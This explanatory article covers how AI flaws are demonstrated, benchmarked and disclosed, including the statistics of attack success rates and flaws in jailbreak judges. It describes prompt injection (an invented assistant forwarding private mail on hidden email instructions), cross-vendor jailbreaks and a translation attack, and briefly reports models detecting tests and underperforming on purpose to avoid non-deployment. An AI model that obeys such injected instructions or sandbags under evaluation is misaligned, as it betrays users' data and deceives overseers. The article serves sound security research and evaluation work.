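# Disclosing and reproducing AI security findings: demonstrations and benchmarked results

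## Background on AI flaws, demonstrations and disclosure

An AI flaw is reproducible behavior by an AI system that goes against its developer's rules or its user's interests, whether or not it counts as a software vulnerability. Academic researchers, security professionals, hobbyists and ordinary customers all find such flaws in systems they did not build. They then have to show that the flaw is real and decide whom to tell. Most of their ways of doing this come from two older fields, software security and machine-learning research, which differ on what counts as proof and when to publish it.

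Take an invented case. An office assistant built on a language model reads its user's email, keeps the calendar and can send messages. A researcher finds that a few sentences buried in an incoming email can cause the assistant to forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. She could report this with a screenshot of the forwarded message sitting in the outbox. Or she could write 200 office tasks, plant a hostile instruction in each, and count how often the assistant carries it out. Her (equally invented) table might look like this:

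| Type of task (50 of each) | Goals met, one attempt | Goals met, best of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising incoming mail | 24 | 41 |
| Arranging meetings | 13 | 30 |
| Filing attachments | 7 | 19 |
| Answering questions about a web page | 2 | 8 |
| All 200 tasks | 46 (23%) | 98 (49%) |

The screenshot is a demonstration, also called a showcase attack, which uses one or a few worked examples to show that an attack can succeed. The 200 tasks become a benchmark once she keeps them fixed, adds a scoring rule and runs them the same way on several systems. The 23% is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met. A judge can be a person, a program or another model. Here a short program is enough, because it only has to check whether the private email left the outbox. The left-hand column uses one-shot scoring, which allows one attempt at each goal.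 The right-hand column uses best-of-K scoring with K set to ten, which counts a goal as met if any of ten attempts succeeds. This more than doubles the headline figure, even though the assistant and the attack are unchanged.

Her attack is a prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon, and the attacker is normally the user. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

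Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would. It needs a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For the office assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who can send one email and wants the user's correspondence. If the attacker is instead a colleague who can edit the shared calendar, the 23% figure no longer describes the risk. The uplift, meaning what an attacker gains from a flaw beyond the tools already available, changes too. A colleague who can already open the mailbox gains almost nothing. If the developer installs a filter and the researcher rewords her email to get past it, she has made an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* complains that many developers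 of AI systems badly underestimate how hostile their surroundings will be. Those developers' assumptions about attackers amount to a threat model, even if they never wrote it down.

### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

A conventional software vulnerability usually starts with a mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Anyone running the same version can trigger it, and the vendor can find the faulty lines and fix them with a patch. MITRE, the American non-profit that manages the CVE catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a component that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

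Many problems with AI models fall outside that definition. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as anything that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten rule about safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malice. The CVE catalogue has had trouble with such cases. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could point to only two entries for machine-learning systems. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about the discovery, but it received no CVE number.

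CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that data shapes an AI model more than a programmer's logic does. Partly for this reason, a model's weak points are hard to locate precisely, though they can still be easy to exploit.

Outputs also vary between runs. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the office assistant may forward the mail on Monday and ignore the identical instruction on Tuesday. Cattell and colleagues note that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and that everyone expects it to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may call only for new training data, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is very useful. (Some failures are so bad that one occurrence is enough to matter.)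 Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

It can also be hard to tell which system a researcher tested. Most people use commercial models through a website or an API (a connection for other programs), and the developer can replace the model behind it without notice. Users cannot see the version, and after a fix nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem, so an honest report can look false within a week. The product's name helps little. Longpre and colleagues point out that "Claude" covers several model families, versions and modes, which people use through Anthropic's own website, its API or other companies' software.

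AI flaws cannot always be patched. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, attributes the uncertain status of AI vulnerabilities to their poor fit with the "patch-to-fix" pattern. For example, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them, and have made little progress on robustness.

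Sinha and colleagues do not overstate the contrast, though. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The internet still depends on the Border Gateway Protocol, which is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases engineers block known exploits, make attacks harder and add further layers of defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about jailbreaks. They say a company that learns of one can usually fix it, and they dispute Google's view that such repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. The two positions are probably about different problems. Blocking a reported jailbreak, and perhaps its close variants, can be quick, but researchers keep finding new ones.

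One technique may also work on several developers' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes two jailbreaks that got past the safeguards of rival products with almost the same wording. It lists eight affected services for the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven for the second. A bug in a shared software library can also affect many products, but the library normally has a maintainer who can fix it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a case with no such maintainer. CERT/CC had warned that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, are open to adversarial examples. It was unclear whom to notify, because the algorithm's inventors had not deployed it in products and there was no list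 of the developers who had.

Finally, the parties may disagree about whether anything failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded to the 2025 report by saying that the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the example. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. Its entry for the first jailbreak reads "Not Affected", although CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected services. Six other companies had sent no statement. CERT/CC itself considered each jailbreak to be of low severity on its own.

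Cattell and colleagues see the same difficulty in content moderation, where a company's rules are so intricate that an outsider can mistake an ordinary error for a scandal. The company can also dismiss a valid complaint on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check. Published policies rarely help, since only 18% of the 264 vendors examined in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) explicitly mention AI-related risks.

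### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

The debate over publishing security weaknesses is older than computing. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins with an 1853 treatise that defended open discussion of insecure locks. Computer specialists at first shared flaws only in private, and from 1989 they could discuss new ones on an exclusive mailing list known as Zardoz. Cautious members only hinted at what they had found, in case attackers gained access to the list. The rationale for secrecy was that attackers cannot use a flaw they don't know about. But secrecy also left administrators unaware of flaws that intruders might already know, and it put little pressure on vendors to fix them.

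In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that infected several thousand computers through known vulnerabilities and weak passwords. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was founded at Carnegie Mellon University the same year, and O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* describes it as a reaction to the internet's first major outbreak. CERT/CC took in reports and passed them to vendors. The security blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, from flyingpenguin, relays the view that people started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 because CERT was handling disclosure badly.

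Many people who posted to Bugtraq believed in full disclosure, which meant publishing the details of a flaw to everyone as soon as possible. Its defenders argued that potential victims should know as much as their attackers, and that vendors fix flaws that the public knows about. Its opponents warned that people would run published attack code without understanding it. The Slammer worm, which hit 75,000 victims within minutes, supported their case. At a conference in 2002, David Litchfield had shown working code for the flaw that Slammer exploited. He later realised that the worm's makers may have used his code as a template, and he began to doubt the value of publishing such code. Vendors did not always act in good faith. In 2005 Cisco had a researcher's slides removed from conference materials and took legal action against him.

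The compromise took shape through deadlines. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy circulated a policy that gave vendors five working days to reply to a report; silence freed the finder to publish. That October CERT/CC announced that it would publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, patch or no patch, with exceptions for unusual cases. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, presented this as a balance between the public's need to know and the vendors' need for time. (Present-day deadlines differ from one organisation to another.)

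For a while people called the middle way "responsible" disclosure, but they meant different things by it. In Duo's account, the finder tells only the vendor and waits for the patch, so the vendor controls the timing. In CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the reporter sets the timetable and the vendor has to adapt. In 2010 Microsoft replaced the loaded word with "coordinated" disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The embargo is the period in between, when the parties keep the flaw from the public.

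Vendors accepted that they could not keep a finding secret forever, and in return got time to prepare a fix before attackers learned of the flaw. Researchers gave up immediate publication in exchange for credit, a date they could hold the vendor to, and, as Cattell and colleagues add, evidence of good faith if lawyers became involved. Users were more likely to hear of a flaw and its remedy together. The arrangement could also cover a whole industry. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system and worked in secret with vendors until they released their patches on the same day. But secrecy could fail, and the details of Kaminsky's flaw soon appeared on a blog.

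A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. The idea became more popular after 2009, when three well-known researchers campaigned under the slogan "No More Free Bugs". A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts.

### The second custom

In machine learning, a new method gets attention for its score on a shared benchmark, and other researchers expect the code so that they can rerun the test. Researchers who study attacks on models largely work the same way. They describe the technique in a paper, release the code and report success rates on several models. Another group tests a defence against that code, and a third may break the defence with an adaptive attack. None of these steps requires researchers to warn anyone privately.

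AI security inherited both customs, and the two reports on the office assistant reflect them. The screenshot resembles the security researcher's proof of concept, which is nearly all the evidence a vendor needs for a bug that behaves the same way every time. The table of 200 tasks follows the custom of machine learning. The communities behind these customs remain surprisingly separate. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on its older counterpart in cybersecurity. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation before an attack. Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge, while others would build separate institutions for AI because they think its problems differ in kind. Meanwhile, many finders follow neither custom and, as Longpre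 and colleagues complain, post their jailbreaks on social media, though reporting channels modelled on software security are now opening.

The customs conflict most directly over whether to publish the attack itself. A benchmark result is easiest to check when its author publishes the exact inputs, but an embargo withholds them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that the AI field had borrowed both concepts and conclusions from the older debate over disclosing software flaws. It argues that publishing a software flaw often favours the defence, but that for AI research this depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether outsiders would discover the same thing independently. By those criteria, a jailbreak that works on eight companies' products and has no lasting fix is a poor candidate for immediate publication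 in full, unless it is already circulating, because secrecy then protects much less.

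## What one demonstration proves and what a benchmark score proves

The researcher with the office assistant has a screenshot of one forwarded email and a table of 200 tasks. Readers might take either of them as support for any of four claims:

- The assistant can forward private mail to a stranger when an incoming email tells it to.
- It does so at a certain rate, such as 23% of tasks on the first attempt.
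- It is less safe than a rival assistant.
- Real users will come to harm because of it.

The screenshot shows that the failure can happen, provided someone else can reproduce it. It gives almost no support to the other claims. The table supports the claim about the rate, but only for these tasks and this attack. To compare two assistants, she would have to run the same test on both, with enough trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. To support the claim about harm, she would need evidence about attackers and victims, which neither the screenshot nor the table contains.

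### Whether the failure can happen

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observing a failure can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a claim of security also covers an indefinite future. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password may have been good enough, or nobody may have tried to guess it yet.

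One reproduced failure is therefore enough to refute a vendor's claim that its assistant cannot leak mail. The vendor can then make a narrower claim, for instance that the assistant cannot leak mail once a new filter is on, and the next finder can try to refute that. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security claims across the field evolve through counterexamples in this way, as Popper thought scientific theories do and Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do.

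What a failure shows also depends on how the tester produced it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's capability to do something from its propensity, or tendency, to attempt it. A model that deceives people when a tester instructs it to has the capability, but the test doesn't show whether it would deceive them uninstructed. The distinction matters less for prompt injection, because the attacker supplies the instruction.

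### What a clean benchmark establishes

Suppose a model goes through 520 harmful requests and fails on none of them. (520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set.) If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean sheet is (1 − p)^520. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057, or 0.57%.

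At any higher rate, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 0.58%. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. It still appears in regulatory guidance on side effects not observed in a drug's clinical trials.

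The true failure rate could be far below 0.57%, or zero, and a benchmark run with no failures cannot show which. The result is also consistent with many failures, since a model that failed on 0.57% of a million such requests would fail 5,700 times. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment causes no harm, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply when a vendor reports a benchmark with no failures.

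### Whether one system is safer than another

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting a bound on one model's rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated tests of two models with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the tests detected the difference only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

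*PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 6 safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 in 72 without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. Because this interval includes zero, the paper does not claim that the instructions reduced safety.

Statistical significance would not settle the matter either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a new jailbreak with a success rate of 65% against 40% for an older one. That 65 exceeds 40 is a description of what happened in the test. To say that the new jailbreak would also succeed more often on other requests is an inference, which needs a suitable sample. To call it superior is an evaluation, and this depends on whether the two rates measure the same thing and whether that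 thing is what people care about. (Success rates often fail on both counts, for reasons that belong with the question of how to measure them.)

### Whether real harm would follow

A flaw can exist, and attacks on it can often succeed in tests, without anyone being harmed. Herley notes that security specialists commonly treat what can happen as if it will happen, reasoning that many computer attacks cost almost nothing to try. But few people would dispute that some possible attacks never happen.

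In the invented case, a user can estimate from the 23% rate how likely a hostile email of the kind tested is to succeed. The number of victims also depends on how many such emails arrive, what the mailboxes contain, and whether the attacker had an easier way in. For a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, the relevant evidence might be a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Records of real attacks would help too. A benchmark can supply one of the rates for an argument about harm, but multiplying that rate by an imagined number of attackers does not produce evidence of harm.

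### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur's single-author preprint, published in July 2026 from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, offers a way to calculate whether a clean benchmark or a single failure should change a reader's mind more. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and rests on a bound for zero observed events that Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised for medicine in 1983. Kaur assumed the failure rates in the examples rather than measuring them.

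Suppose a system fails at rate p under the riskier of two hypotheses and at p/2 under the safer one. Kaur chose half because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. Readers multiply their prior odds on the riskier hypothesis by this ratio, so a value above 1 raises those odds, a value below 1 lowers them, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

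For a clean sheet in n trials the ratio is

L₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With p = 0.1% and n = 520, a clean sheet has a 59.4% chance under the riskier hypothesis and a 77.1% chance under the safer one, so L₀ = 0.77. For exactly one failure, the riskier hypothesis gives n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), and the safer one gives the same expression with p/2 in place of p. The n cancels, which leaves

L₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n−1) = 1.54.

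A reader who began at even odds would put the riskier hypothesis at about 44% after the result with no failures and 61% after the single failure. Neither result should change anyone's estimate much. Kaur measures the changes in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The change is 0.38 bits for the result with no failures and 0.63 bits for the single failure.

The best result a system can get on a benchmark is no failures, so 0.38 bits is the most evidence for safety that these 520 trials could provide. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can move belief under a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or relabelling the results cannot raise it. The ceiling depends heavily on how common the failure is. If the riskier hypothesis puts the rate at 1%, 458 clean trials are enough to shift the odds tenfold. At 0.01%, the same shift takes 46,049.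 With a limit of 100,000 trials, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds if the riskier hypothesis puts the rate below about 0.0014%.

Kaur uses this result to argue that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless are wrong about common failures, for which a few hundred prompts are enough. Kaur also faults developers for citing a clean benchmark as evidence against rare catastrophic failures, and says they should look for another kind of evidence instead of adding more prompts.

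The crossing rate is the value of p at which a run with no failures and a run with one failure are equally strong evidence. Over n trials, a run with no failures shifts the natural log of the odds by about np/2 towards safety, and a run with one failure shifts it by about ln 2 − np/2 towards risk. These are equal when np = ln 2, so the crossing rate for 520 trials is 0.693/520, or about 0.13%. Below that rate, the run with one failure is stronger evidence, and above it, the run with no failures is.

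There is a trap in this comparison, because "stronger" refers only to size. At p = 1% the riskier hypothesis predicts about five failures in 520 trials, and the safer one predicts two or three. A single failure is then a surprisingly good result, and it favours the safer hypothesis by nearly seven to one. Kaur's table lists the sizes without their directions. With the directions restored, the likelihood ratios for 520 trials are:

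| Failure rate under the riskier hypothesis | Clean sheet | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07, favours safer (3.78 bits) | 0.15, favours safer (2.77 bits) |
| 0.5% | 0.27, favours safer (1.88 bits) | 0.54, favours safer (0.88 bits) |
| 0.1% | 0.77, favours safer (0.38 bits) | 1.54, favours riskier (0.63 bits) |
| 0.01% | 0.97, favours safer (0.04 bits) | 1.95, favours riskier (0.96 bits) |

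At about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure is no evidence either way, and above that it points towards safety. Kaur mentions this reversal, but the paper's summary says that above the crossing rate a clean sheet outweighs a single reproduced failure, which suggests that the two results point in opposite directions. A clean sheet outweighs an opposing failure only between about 0.13% and 0.27%. At 1%, where Kaur gives the clean sheet 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, both results point towards safety.

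In these calculations, "one failure" means exactly one failure counted in 520 trials, not a screenshot of a failure. Kaur separately considers whether a system can fail at all. A reproduced finding with a 5% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds that the system can fail this way by twenty, while a run with no failures hardly changes them. Kaur warns against comparing such a figure with the 0.77, because they measure different things.

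### Tests that succeed on everything

The same reasoning applies to attacks more elaborate than a fixed list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure gets a harmful output from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable system. The likelihood ratio is q₁/q₀ when the procedure succeeds and (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) when it fails.

Suppose an expert's attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful attempt then divides the odds of an unsafe system by nine. This is 3.17 bits, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would supply in the 0.1% example. If the attack works on 90% of both kinds, both ratios equal 1, and neither success nor failure reveals which kind of system the expert was testing. A published success rate of 90% looks identical in the two cases. (These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, not measurements of any real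 attack.)

A benchmark can easily count acceptable behavior as unsafe by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a safe model might answer. To find out whether a test distinguishes unsafe systems from acceptable ones, its developers need to run it on a system they know is unsafe and on one they have good reason to consider acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but hardly ever report how often their tests succeed on them.

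### When the assumptions fail

The calculations for benchmarks assume independent trials, but benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In the extreme case, 520 prompts made from 52 templates, each in ten interchangeable versions, amount to 52 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. With a mild correlation of 0.1 within each group of ten, a standard correction reduces the effective number of trials to about 274. Kaur recommends that correction only as a rough guide and prefers to model the dependence directly.

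What counts as a trial also matters. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. Trials by human attackers can also be miscounted. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has carried out one trial. Counting it as a hundred would make an unsuccessful attack look far more reassuring than it is.

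Testing one response per prompt can also miss rare harmful answers and differences between models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. With a single response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

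Brute force on that scale takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They steer a copy of the model towards unsafe behaviour, collect its outputs, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Kaur's limits assume unweighted trials, so this technique partly avoids them. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside researcher using a commercial product normally lacks.

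The bound of 0.57% applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary use, but the comparison does not show how much they differ from real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

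Even when the requests are representative, a small test can miss failures that appear once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which stops being true if an attacker invents a new technique.

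Finally, a model may behave differently under test. Summerfield and colleagues describe one experiment in which models could, with high sensitivity, tell test transcripts from real conversations. In another, a model did worse at mathematics after reading that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. If a model becomes cautious whenever a prompt resembles a test, then 520 clean answers may all reflect that caution, and another 5,000 would add very little evidence. This problem affects demonstrations less, because caution under test makes failures harder to find. The main weakness of a demonstration is that an artificial set-up may invite the failure.

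### The case for and against demonstrations

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt demonstrations from most of their criticism. They accept that red teaming often works as an "existence proof" and can uncover "unknown unknowns". A benchmark measures only the failures its designers thought to include. The researcher's 200 tasks all hide the hostile instruction in text, so they could never reveal that the assistant also obeys instructions in a photograph, which someone trying out the product for an afternoon might notice.

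A demonstration is also easier to check than a benchmark score. A vendor can send itself the hostile email and look in the outbox within minutes. To check the 23%, it would need all 200 tasks, the judge, the settings and the same version of the assistant.

The main objection is selection, because a screenshot does not show how many attempts came before it. Suppose again that the failure rate is either 0.1% or half that. If the researcher succeeded on her first attempt, the likelihood ratio is 2. If she tried 5,000 times and published one success, she had a 99% chance of getting her screenshot at the higher rate and a 92% chance at the lower one, so the ratio is only 1.08. The screenshot is identical in both cases and proves that the failure can happen, but in the second case it provides almost no evidence of how common the failure is.

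A finder with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate a minimum failure rate for a demonstration. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers to a given prompt and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. However selectively they search, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers they missed could only add to the total. Ordinary sampling cannot provide such a minimum when no failure appears, because the true rate could be zero.

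Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, show how selective reporting can mislead a whole field. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers noted the most impressive feats, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, without asking how often chance would produce them. Then Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and discovered that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding collapsed after he published. Summerfield and colleagues want fewer anecdotes and proper control conditions, but they do not dismiss the risk of scheming, and they grant that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful.

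Benchmark scores are open to selection too. Most jailbreaks have adjustable settings, and authors tend to publish the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of one attack, which disguises requests in a code, on Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, but the average was 16%, so reporting only the best rate would overstate typical performance about fivefold. It would also understate the model's exposure, because all 100 requests succeeded under at least one variant. Maple and colleagues want authors to publish the best rate, the average, and the share of requests that succeed under at least one of the variants they tried. This should take little extra work, since anyone who reports a best result has already run the other variants.

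## Measuring attack success so that results can be compared

The researcher measured a 23% attack success rate against the office assistant. The vendor will want to know whether next month's version does better, and other researchers will want to know whether their attacks beat hers. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify such comparisons. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In their medical analogy, a trial fails this condition if it compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients it enrols. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures what it is meant to. A trial that compared three-year survival on both treatments would fail this second condition if one hospital did not record some of its deaths.

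Checking either condition requires knowing what the tester wanted to measure, which papers on jailbreaks often leave vague. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers specify it as a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of the goals an attacker might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The test uses a judge to approximate the criterion and a list of goals to approximate the distribution. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) is only an estimate of the true success rate defined by the threat model, which is the quantity people want to compare.

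Running the same test on two systems helps but does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trained its newer model on the benchmark's questions, the test does not measure the same thing on that model as on the older one. Nor do the tests always have to be identical. A tester comparing toxic speech in English and French needs a single definition of toxic speech but a separate set of prompts for each language.

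### What counts as success

A definition of attack success can be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Many jailbreak papers have used a definition only somewhat better, counting an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined which responses this definition wrongly counts as successes. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed the promising start of an answer about bombs. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the full answers were vacuous or incoherent, and the one about bombs contained nothing anyone could act on. They then spent $2,500 paying five people to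 rate 1,361 responses from four models to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order.

Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks often make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. They therefore built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, whose judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. This score better reflects what an attacker wants, although a convincing answer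 can still be wrong.

The models in that study are old, but the measurement problem remains. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, sending each model 50 requests per attack. Translating requests into little-spoken languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when they scored responses by searching for refusal phrases. When a language model scored the responses using StrongREJECT's instructions, the attack succeeded in only 4 cases (2.7%) and fell from first to last among the eight. They read one model's 50 responses to this attack and found that 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

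The right criterion for a successful attack depends on the harm. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they work, whereas a threatening letter can do harm as soon as someone sends it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run. That is a sensible test of whether safety training held, but a poor measure of uplift. For the office assistant, the criterion is simply whether private information from the mailbox reached the stranger.

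### Which goals to test

Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. A model weak on this one topic therefore loses as many points as a model with 24 unrelated weaknesses. Other sets include questions that nobody could answer, such as "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" with no symptoms given. Some include requests that a model has little reason to refuse, such as one for ideas on using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. Near-duplicates are also hard to remove. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had picked to avoid them, but it still has three requests about making explosives and three about breaking into government databases.

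Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had used in 2024 to test models against OpenAI's ban on political activities. They compared each prompt with the policy probably then in force. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something rather than telling it to. When one prompt asked whether it could help produce a large number of campaign posts, Llama 3 replied by requesting more details. It refused the one prompt that called for a clear violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

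The count of one in ten depends on how the critics read the policy, and another reader could classify several borderline prompts differently. But a tester could have noticed a problem without reading the policy, because the success rates were high before any attack. On Chu and colleagues' full set of 160 prompts, their judge counted 31% to 52% of the answers as successes with no jailbreak, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Either the models had almost no safeguards in those categories or the prompts were not very harmful.

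Comparisons between categories need similar care. The office assistant followed the hostile instruction in 48% of the mail-summarising tasks and 4% of the web-page tasks. It may be more resistant to instructions in web pages, or the researcher may have written weaker instructions for those tasks. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing scores on a beginner's exam in one subject with scores on a graduate exam in another. If the researcher drew the tasks from a record of real attacks, the two rates would at least describe how often each kind of attack succeeds in practice.

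### What the attacker may do

Two attacks with the same score can require very different resources. In one attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, a program with access to the model's internals took 250 steps to improve a string of characters, with 512 candidates in each batch, before the model gave the one response that was scored. Another attack needed only a fixed template and one message. Counting responses would make the two attacks appear to require the same resources.

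Testers should also state whether the attack was developed on the model under test or a different one, and whether it was tuned on the requests used to compute the score. If it was tuned on those requests, the score does not show how well the attack would work on new ones.

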